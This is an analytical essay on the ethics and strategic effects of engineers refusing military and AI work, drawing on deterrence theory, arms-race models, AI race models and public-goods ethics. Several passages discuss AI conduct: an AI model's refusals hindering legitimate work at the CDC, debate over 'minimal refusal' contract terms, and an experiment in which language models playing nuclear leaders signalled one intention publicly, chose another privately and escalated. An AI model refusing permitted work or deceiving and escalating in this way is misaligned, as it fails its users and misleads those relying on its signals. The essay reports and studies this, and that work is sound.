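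Thomson attributed people's silence to what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official gives way on today's decision to keep some influence over tomorrow's, then gives way tomorrow for the same reason. Officials also avoided resigning because it would end even a small chance of preventing something bad. Their superiors put the doubters to work on public relations because they were good at soothing critics of the war. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

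Hirschman used Thomson's account in his book to argue that the doubters had given up their strongest form of pressure, the threat to resign in protest. This weakens the advice that engineers should join a weapons programme and improve it from within, because a critic whom nobody expects to leave is easy to ignore. But Thomson took part in the events he described, and he accepted that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

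His essay also contains evidence for the other side. The State Department's Far Eastern bureau had lost its best China experts in the purges of the McCarthy era, and by 1961 its remaining members were mostly committed to a single hard line. As the war grew, "can-do guys" replaced the pessimistic specialists. Critics of refusal predict this kind of decline, but people who remain after a purge learn that frankness can end a career, a threat that voluntary resignations do not carry. Diplomats in Saigon did hold back reports because they remembered what had happened to their colleagues.

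OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gives some evidence of how much staff opinion counts in an AI company that deals with the military. In February 2026, the company agreed to offer ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it had first spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. Managers' worry about staff opinion evidently slowed the decision but did not stop it.

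### How much one careless person matters

Suppose a missile works only if 100 people each do one task correctly, and each has a 99% chance of doing so. The chance that the missile works is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each person's chance rises to 99.5%, the chance that the missile works rises to about 61%. Small differences in care therefore have a large effect when every task is essential. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of wages and development on this multiplication and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

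Replacing one worker has a much smaller effect. If one of the 100 workers succeeds with probability 0.95 and the rest stay at 0.99, the chance that all succeed falls only from 37% to 35%, even though that worker makes five times as many mistakes. If the replacement makes a tenth more mistakes than the refuser, the chance falls by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Most programmes also check the work. The table shows the chance that the missile works if an inspector finds and corrects a given share of the mistakes.

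| Team of 100 | No inspector | Half of mistakes caught | 90% of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| One at 0.95, the rest at 0.99 | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| Ten at 0.95, the rest at 0.99 | 24% | 49% | 87% |
| All at 0.95 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |

With a good inspector, even ten careless workers lower the chance that the missile works by only about three percentage points. But if a good inspector resigns and the next one catches half the mistakes instead of 90%, that chance drops from 90% to 61%. The fear that one refusal will make a weapon unsafe is therefore more justified when the refuser checks other people's work than when the refuser does one task among many.

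The model leaves out spare parts and back-up systems, which usually keep a single mistake from ruining a real missile. It also leaves out the way mistakes cluster, for instance when a manager sets an impossible deadline and everyone hurries. It covers only technical care, but a missile that works perfectly can still hit a hospital because nobody asked whether the target list was out of date.

### Rules, testers and contracts

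Military organisations try to make care depend less on individual character. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board drafted the principles after consulting outside experts for more than a year. Their adoption was a modest success for people who chose to work with the Pentagon on safety.

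Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut in its staff from 94 people to about 45. The armed services carry out most of the tests themselves, so the cut does not halve the number of tests, but it leaves about half as many people to scrutinise the results. That probably matters more to the safety of American weapons than the scruples of any one engineer, because the office oversees every major programme.

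A customer can also ask for a less cautious product. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, under which OpenAI would supply models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

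Building a model with a low refusal rate is not necessarily careless. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hindered legitimate work, and a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents cannot help an officer plan a defence against them. But refusals are also one of the few checks that work while a model is being used. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a low refusal rate probably meant "little or no safeguards". She also worried that private companies were making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

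If OpenAI's account is right, it kept a harmful clause out of its military contract, which is what critics of refusal hope careful suppliers will do. Its other safeguards are harder to assess. The Intercept reports that, despite the limits Altman announced, the deal as drafted allows any use the government considers legal. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told The Intercept in March that OpenAI might know its limits were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. If the two sides do read the limits differently, the limits protect nobody until someone tests them.

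### The call to leave AI companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit the companies that build the most advanced models. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is mainly about the risk that people will lose control of AI, not about military work. But the Pentagon buys from the same companies, and the employees he addressed are among those most likely to object to a clause about minimal refusals.

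Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work was failing to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of shipping the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, on colleagues who had accepted the race and kept their heads down, trying to make their own work as safe as possible. This closely resembles Thomson's effectiveness trap. Bengio has an interest in the answer, since he invited readers to join organisations like LawZero, his own non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

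Some people who share these fears have stayed. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Vietnam doubters, by contrast, kept such views inside the government. Others have joined the companies despite the risks. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he left a grant-maker, where he had studied the dangers of AI, to help design Claude's character. In the error model, that job is closer to the inspector's than to one task among a hundred, because it affects how Claude behaves in every conversation. If everyone with Carlsmith's worries took Bengio's advice, someone less worried would do that job.

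Another argument for staying is that an insider could raise the alarm at a critical moment. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, doubts this would work. Companies will probably reserve the most important information for senior staff, an insider gets only one chance to go public, and the warning signs may not be clear enough to justify using it. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, thinks people concerned about AI safety put too much effort into friendly relations with the companies. Funding and status tend to go to insiders, and junior researchers are cautious about criticising companies. Like Thomson, Douglas thinks people can feel pressure to stay silent even when no one forbids dissent.

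People who leave can also speak out. Coxon's announcement set off a surge of public attention to the risks of AI, which grew when company chiefs called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). It also prompted Hubinger to reply from inside the company. Hirschman's railway customers had no such effect, because they switched to lorries without telling anyone why. A quiet resignation, such as Rotblat's from the atomic bomb project, is more like their exit than Coxon's.

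Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and is joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. A move like this removes a careful person from the company but may add an outside evaluator. It could reduce risk even if the replacement at Anthropic is less careful, provided that the company lets outsiders closely examine its models.

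That condition is much harder to meet for military work. Three researchers who resigned from Google over its military contracts cannot check how the armed forces use its models on secret networks. Their former colleagues may not be able to either, since Anthropic, at least, could not see what anyone asked Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The military's own testers and lawyers are largely responsible for checking that use.

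## Whether a weaker military makes war more likely

Critics of refusal usually assume that if it leaves the armed forces with less or worse technology, the country is more likely to be attacked. Scott Rutter, a retired American infantry commander, argued in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the American military's edge increasingly depends on AI, and that China is investing heavily in the same abilities without equivalent ethical limits. If American AI companies opt out on their own, Rutter wrote, they hand the work to foreign states or to domestic competitors with weaker commitments. The military loses little if a domestic competitor takes over the work, so the danger of attack comes from China pulling ahead.

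Rutter thought Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons and surveillance were legitimate, but he wanted an independent panel to set binding rules instead of leaving them to one company's contract.

### When a small loss matters

The burglar in the street of twenty houses weighed what he could steal against the risk of arrest. A hostile state, which theorists of deterrence call the challenger, can do a similar sum. It attacks if

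p × V > c

Suppose a challenger attacks when pV > c, where p is its chance of winning, V is what victory would be worth to it, and c is the cost of fighting. If V is 100 and c is 40, it attacks when it puts its chance of winning above 40%. If refusals weaken the defending country enough to raise that chance by two percentage points, a rise from 39% to 41% leads to war, but a rise from 10% to 12% does not.

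No leader knows p exactly. The table assumes that the challenger's estimate is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is five points.

| Challenger's true chance of winning | Chance of attack before refusals | Chance of attack after refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, rising to 12% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30%, rising to 32% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 39%, rising to 41% | 42% | 58% |
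| 50%, rising to 52% | 98% | 99% |

Two points of military advantage add 16 percentage points to the risk of war when the challenger is close to attacking, and almost nothing when it is far from doing so. They also matter little in the last row, where the defender is already so weak that an attack is almost certain. A critic of refusal therefore has to show that the country is near the point where a challenger would decide to attack. Few people think a foreign army is close to invading the American mainland. The decision to attack Taiwan is much more finely balanced, and an engineer who refuses to work on anti-ship missiles could affect it more.

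Weapons can also deter by raising c. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the strength to stop an attack from the power to hurt the attacker. Strength matters only relative to the enemy's, so two armies cannot both be the stronger, but two countries can both hurt each other terribly because one side's suffering does little to reduce the other's. Schelling remarked that nobody believed the Russians could take New York, but nobody doubted that they could destroy people and buildings there.

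Some refusals are much safer than others. If two tank armies are evenly matched, a country that loses 5% of its fighting power may tempt its neighbour to attack. But a country whose missiles could destroy 48 cities after absorbing an attack, instead of 50, can still threaten almost as much damage. This is one reason the United States could give up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

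The argument holds only while the missiles can survive an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that breakthroughs made with AI might leave the United States unable to strike back. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. A rival using AI could find a way to track submarines far faster than the navy could rebuild its fleet. Engineers who keep submarines hidden may therefore matter more to deterrence than those who improve the warheads the submarines carry.

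### Frightening a rival

The deterrence model treats the challenger's hostility as fixed. The political scientist Robert Jervis instead asked, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), how states can end up in danger even if all of them want only to keep what they have. He began with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, yet each will chase a rabbit if he suspects another is about to. In the same way, states may all prefer mutual disarmament and still arm, because the worst outcome is to be unarmed among armed neighbours.

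Arming makes states more suspicious of each other, because most weapons that protect one state can threaten another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this argument half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

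Jervis thought the security dilemma was driven most strongly by the harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival that turned out to be hostile. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other states would do because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it was surrounded by strong powers. Jervis saw the same difference in the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. In terms of the deterrence model, the two sides disagreed about how close the country was to the threshold.

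The security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A minefield across a country's own harbour threatens only ships that try to enter. Refusing to lay one leaves the harbour open without reassuring anybody, whereas refusing to build a long-range bomber may calm a nervous neighbour. Most scholars therefore regard technology that favours attack as dangerous, but Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

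A country deciding how much to arm needs to know its rival's motives. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the usual advice is to deter, from insecure ones, which arm out of fear and may become more dangerous in response to a build-up. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls with some surprise that Jervis himself concluded that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. Nazi Germany is the clearest example of a greedy state, and Britain and France rearmed against it from 1935. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, they hoped to arm just enough to make Hitler negotiate, while he hoped they would not build up their forces until he was far ahead. Both hopes failed because each side armed in response to the other.

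Whether a build-up is wise therefore depends on the circumstances. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) argues that a state should arm if that is the best available way to protect its interests, even if arming provokes a war. Otherwise, a build-up makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for Austria's defence ministry (BMLV), reports that Glaser judged nearly all the states in his twentieth-century cases to have armed against their own interests. The cases included the German navy before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. Pankratz adds that all of them involve roughly equal great powers, so they offer little guidance to small states. Glaser's argument also implies that a state puts itself at risk if it fails to arm when it should.

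### Both arguments in one model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, left the Meteorological Office in 1920 because the Air Ministry had taken it over. He later turned to the mathematics of war. His equations describe two countries with x and y units of arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's arms grow. k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, a measures how strongly expense holds it back, and g measures its drive to arm whatever the rival does. In the second equation, l, b and h measure the same things for the rival.

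Suppose a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10. Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, so x = 0.5y + 10 and y = 0.5x + 10, and each country settles at 20. Now suppose that widespread refusal cuts the first country's own drive from 10 to 7. Then x = 0.5y + 7, and the first country settles at 16 while its rival settles at 18. Someone worried about the security dilemma would welcome the fall in total arms from 40 to 34, but a critic of refusal would fear the consequences of the first country having fewer arms than its rival.

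How much support each side of the argument gets depends on how strongly the rival reacts. In each row of the next table, both countries start at 20 and the first country's drive falls from 10 to 7, so only the rival differs between rows.

| How the rival reacts | First country | Rival | Total arms | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly (l = 0.9, h = 2) | 14.5 | 15.1 | 29.6 | 0.5 |
| Moderately (l = 0.5, h = 10) | 16 | 18 | 34 | 2 |
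| Not at all (l = 0, h = 20) | 17 | 20 | 37 | 3 |

When a country reduces its arms, a rival that arms mostly out of fear reduces its own by almost as much, while a rival with its own reasons to arm makes no reduction and gains the biggest lead.

In the deterrence model, if a country's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, the rival's chance rises from 50% to about 51% in the first row, 53% in the second and 54% in the third. With a prize worth 100 and a cost of 52, the rival would attack in the second and third rows. But a rival that arms out of fear probably places little value on conquest. If it values the prize at only 30, it does not come close to attacking in any row.

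If k × l is larger than a × b in this model, each side reacts so strongly that arms grow without limit, and cutting g slows the growth without stopping it. The equations fitted the European arms race of 1909 to 1914 well, but they include the quantity of arms and not their quality. They also describe whole countries, so if others take over the work that an engineer refuses, g stays at 10.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), the political scientist James Fearon models how far two states can limit their arms before attacking becomes worthwhile for one of them, a limit he calls the "war constraint". In this model, arms also affect how states settle disputes without fighting. A country with 16 units of arms against a rival's 18 might therefore avoid war but still have to accept a worse border or fishing treaty, which is part of the national security risk that refusal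 can create.

### What past arms races show

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether arms races tend to end in war. Miller (2025) reprints the main counts and adds a new one. Each study takes a set of disputes or confrontations between states and compares those that followed an arms race with those that did not.

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without an arms race |
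|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace overstated the link between arms races and war. Paul Diehl could not reproduce his measure of arms races, which may have included some one-sided build-ups, and most of the wars Wallace counted separately were parts of the two world wars. Diehl's own analysis found a link weak enough to be due to chance. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then found a positive link across several measures and sets of disputes, even without the contested cases from the world wars. Miller notes that Wallace's critics showed the link to be weaker than he had claimed, but did not show that arms races bring peace.

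All these counts start with disputes, in which deterrence has already failed, so they miss any arms race that prevented a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this by identifying arms races between pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence.

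States that already expect to fight will arm first, so an arms race can come before a war without causing it. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research on whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for hostility that might cause both, and the link remained. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the link depends on whether the states are already rivals, so the same build-up may be much less dangerous between countries with no history of hostility.

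This research gives refusers only modest support. If Miller's 95 confrontations after a build-up had become wars at the ordinary rate of 8%, there would have been about eight wars instead of 20. Even if arms races caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 12 of the 200 wars in the data. The studies also compare mutual build-ups with their absence, but an engineer who refuses affects only one side, and slowing one country while its rival keeps building is not the same as having no race. The research supports critics of refusal even less, because they need evidence that arming against a rival usually prevents war, and these studies do not provide it.

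### Races in which haste cuts safety

Rivals can also harm themselves by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and suggests that the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

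Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, capability can affect the race as much as skimping on safety, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, and if one of the five drops out on principle, it falls to 75%. If two teams are half as hostile to each other, both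 choose complete safety.

The result changes when every team knows how capable the others are. The most capable team then wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a lead of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. If staff refusals at the leading team shrink the lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If refusals at the second team widen the lead to 0.5, the chance falls to 50%. An American AI researcher who believes that the United States is ahead of China, and who fears a reckless race more than defeat, therefore has a reason to stay, while a Chinese researcher who shares these views has a reason to leave.

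In more recent models, too, competition causes much of the danger. In the baseline case of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing laboratories cause a catastrophe with a probability of about 75%. Full coordination would cut that by 69 percentage points, and removing the prize for coming first would alone cut it by 63. But the prize accounts for only about 39% of the reducible risk if each laboratory is first made to take account of the danger it creates for the others. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

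Rivals in these models do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, both hold back out of self-interest, and in between either can happen. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous. A refuser who reveals how far a project has advanced could therefore either slow a race or speed it up.

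*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when a rival may get ahead. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

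The results did not support the hypotheses the two researchers had registered in advance. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a detectable difference. Looking again at the data, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with odds nearly twice as high in the fullest analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. If governments behave like the participants, refusals that put a country behind could make its remaining laboratories less careful, in addition to depriving them of any care the refusers had brought to the work.

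### Weapons that reward striking first

In some crises, the amount of arms matters less than who can use them first. A later chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), describes how this worked in 1914. The continental powers had based their plans on railways that could carry whole armies to the border in days. Once mobilisation started, it was dangerous to stop, and a country's preparations to defend itself looked exactly like preparations to attack. Schelling thought the likelihood of war depended on how great the reward was for "jumping the gun".

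Suppose a country loses 40 if it strikes first, 60 if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither does. It does better to strike if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 40/60, or about 67%. If both sides build accurate missiles that can destroy the other's weapons on the ground, the country might lose only 20 by striking first and 100 if its rival does. It then does better to strike once it puts the chance of an attack above 20%, so a suspicion that used to be harmless can start a war. If both sides instead hide their weapons in submarines, the country might lose 58 by striking first and 60 if its rival does. It then does better to wait unless it is about 97% sure that an attack is coming.

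In this model, refusing to build the accurate missiles lowers the risk of war, while refusing to build the submarines raises it. Schelling similarly argued that the Polaris submarine was expensive because it had to survive an attack, and that the expense did not make it a better weapon for starting a war. He also warned that cutting the number of weapons to prevent accidents can backfire if it leaves a country with too few to wait calmly through a false alarm.

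Shoer, the aerospace engineer, put missile defence on the list of work that colleagues should refuse. Schelling's reasoning suggests that its effect on the risk of war depends on the system. Missile defences increase the temptation to strike first if they work much better against an enemy whose missiles a surprise attack has already reduced. They reduce that temptation if they mainly protect a country's own missiles, because an attacker then gains little from a surprise attack. An engineer who helps to protect missile silos may therefore make both countries safer, but using the same radar to protect cities may make them less safe.

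Military AI could give leaders less time to make decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and might tempt states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI without recognising how it may upset deterrence, and urges researchers to help design limits. Someone who refuses to build the weapons could usefully do this work, which needs much of the same technical knowledge.

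Some strategists want states to deter one another from racing to the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for cooperation instead, and points out that such threats work only if every government believes them, so a government that misses the warning could start a conflict. Both a race and a system of threats raise the risk of escalation.

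An experiment with AI models gives another reason for caution about credible threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model publicly signalled its intentions and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The other side responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. When each side found the other's threats credible, the conflict sped up. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

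GPT-5.2 also became far more willing to escalate when games had a time limit, and it won 75% of those games but none of the open-ended ones. Unlike human leaders, the models had no population to lose, and companies have since released stronger models. The results are better evidence about the risks of asking AI for advice in a crisis than about how presidents respond to threats. An engineer who refuses to connect such a model to a nuclear command system may reduce the danger considerably without weakening the military much.

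### The same refusal in another country

In the deterrence model, refusal can prevent a war if the refuser's country is the one considering an attack. Critics usually imagine that it is the one under threat. Suppose the challenger has a 41% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war costs 40. It attacks because its expected gain of 41 exceeds the cost. If its own engineers refuse to work and its chance falls to 39%, it does not attack, whereas in the earlier example a two-point loss for the defender led to war.

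Refusals can also make the challenger's own people safer. Germany's rearmament in the 1930s led to a war that destroyed much of the country. If engineers had slowed it enough to deter Hitler, they would have made Germans safer as well as Poles. But refusals prevent a war only if they weaken the challenger enough to change its decision. If its chance of winning falls only from 60% to 58%, it attacks anyway, and some of its soldiers may die because of the refusals. Israel's killing of Iranian scientists also rested on the idea that a dangerous state is less dangerous with fewer specialists.

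A critic can consistently say that American engineers endanger peace by refusing military work and still welcome the same refusal in China, but the critic has to show that China is more likely than the United States to start a war. People tend to judge their own country kindly on this point, as the British did when they overlooked what their navy could do to German trade. An engineer can check for this bias by imagining a colleague in the rival country who is designing the same weapon and believes just as sincerely that it is for defence.

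The United States also shows why a country may not fit either description for long. In March 2026 it was at war with Iran, while its forces elsewhere were trying to deter attacks on allies. Someone who opposed the war with Iran and supported the defence of Taiwan would have wanted to weaken the American military in one place and strengthen it in the other. Refusing to write targeting software cannot do both, because the software works equally well in either place. A company might try to restrict by contract which wars its software is used in, but neither of Anthropic's two limits distinguished one war from another.

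## Whether refusers are free riders

Critics complain that refusal leaves the country with too little protection, and that it is unfair even when the country is no less protected. Neighbours could make the same two complaints about the one house in twenty that does not pay for a shared night guard. An answer to one complaint may not answer the other.

### Too little defence

National defence is a public good, so most of the benefit of each contribution goes to other people. People who weigh only their own benefit therefore contribute too little.

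Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to military allies. Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose they share a radar network and each engineer on it costs $180,000 a year. Each additional engineer is less useful than the last. Big Atlantis values the nth engineer at $600,000 minus $4,000 × n, and Little Atlantis, which is half the size, values each engineer half as much. On its own, Big Atlantis would hire 105 engineers, because the 105th is worth $180,000 to it, and Little Atlantis would hire 60. When they are allied, Big Atlantis still hires 105 and Little Atlantis hires nobody, since a 106th engineer would be worth only $88,000 to it.

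The two countries together would do best with 120 engineers, but they have only 105. This shortage makes a refusal more costly. If one engineer leaves and nobody fills the post, they lose protection worth $270,000 a year and save a salary of $180,000.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on NATO's 14 members with reported budgets in 1964. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States. It was fighting to defeat an independence movement in Angola, a goal its allies did not share, and countries do not free ride on spending that benefits only themselves. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveyed 25 years of later work, including models in which military spending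 produces both shared and private benefits.

One engineer in a large country is in much the same position as a very small ally. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that neutralist and pacifist ideas appealed to small countries partly because even large sacrifices by them would hardly change the balance of power. A critic may suspect that an engineer's scruples are similarly convenient, since one person's work would hardly affect national security.

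An ordinary free rider saves money by not contributing, but an engineer who refuses a weapons job usually does not. Governments deal with free riding on defence by collecting taxes, which they use to pay engineers. Someone who turns down the job still pays the taxes and gives up a salary that may well be higher than they could earn elsewhere, since Swiss industries that students rated as more immoral tended to pay more. Free riding could still leave a country with too little defence if voters chose too small a budget. Refusals would add to that shortage only where the military could not replace the people who refused.

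### Best shots and weakest links

In the alliance model, protection is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods depend instead on the smallest or the largest contribution.

Suppose twenty engineers each remove five faults a week from the software that routes an army's supplies. Together they remove 100 a week, and if one refuses, the total falls to 95.

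Suppose five engineers each protect one entrance to a military computer network. An intruder needs only one way in, so the network is only as safe as its worst-protected entrance. Hirshleifer called this the *weakest-link* rule. If four of the engineers do excellent work and the fifth leaves without a successor, the work of the other four adds very little protection.

Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts. Suppose five teams design devices to jam an enemy radar, with ranges of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 50 kilometres, and the army builds only the best. The range stays at 50 kilometres if the team with the 20-kilometre design refuses, but falls to 35 if the team with the 50-kilometre design does.

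Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide best-shot goods even more than goods for which efforts simply add up, but underprovide weakest-link goods much less. A jammer designer can hope that another team will succeed, but an engineer who protects an entrance knows that nobody else's work can make up for neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed these predictions. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. The physicists who agreed to work on the hydrogen bomb once the Korean War began may have felt the same pressure.

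Individual efforts probably combine differently at different stages of weapons research. The search for a new idea is mostly best-shot. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) describes the hunt for a terrorist plot this way, because only one intelligence agency needs to uncover it. Los Alamos likewise needed only one workable design for a hydrogen bomb. Building the weapon is closer to weakest-link, because one bad part can make it fail, though inspectors and spare parts help. Upkeep, such as fixing faults in supply software, depends mostly on total effort.

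While teams are searching for an idea, most refusals do no harm to the result and a few do a great deal, and nobody can tell in advance which. The average loss depends on how many other teams are trying. If each team's design gets a random score between 0 and 100, the best of ten designs scores about 91 on average and the best of nine scores 90, so one refusal lowers the average by about a point. The best of two designs scores about 67 on average and a single design scores 50, so a refusal lowers the average by about 17 points.

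### When free riding is unfair

The complaint about fairness remains even if the military loses nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection to harmless free riding is that free riders claim a privilege that they rely on others not to claim. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a version of this principle in 1955, arguing that people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to expect the same from those who benefit. In 1964 John Rawls followed Hart in using this duty of fair play to explain why citizens should obey the law.

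By 1971 Rawls had narrowed the principle to just institutions and to people who had voluntarily accepted the benefits or taken advantage of them. Hardly anyone can decline a state's protection, so the principle no longer explained why most citizens should obey. Robert Nozick criticised Hart's version in 1974. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system to entertain the area and then demand that everyone take a turn running it. Nozick thought a resident who had never asked for the entertainment could fairly refuse.

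Hart's defenders reply with the example of a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers. Each villager would gain far more from the fence than they would lose by helping to build it, the villagers share the work fairly, and they cannot build a fence that protects only those who asked for it. It seems unfair for a villager to refuse to help, even one who, like the people entertained in Nozick's example, never asked for the benefit.

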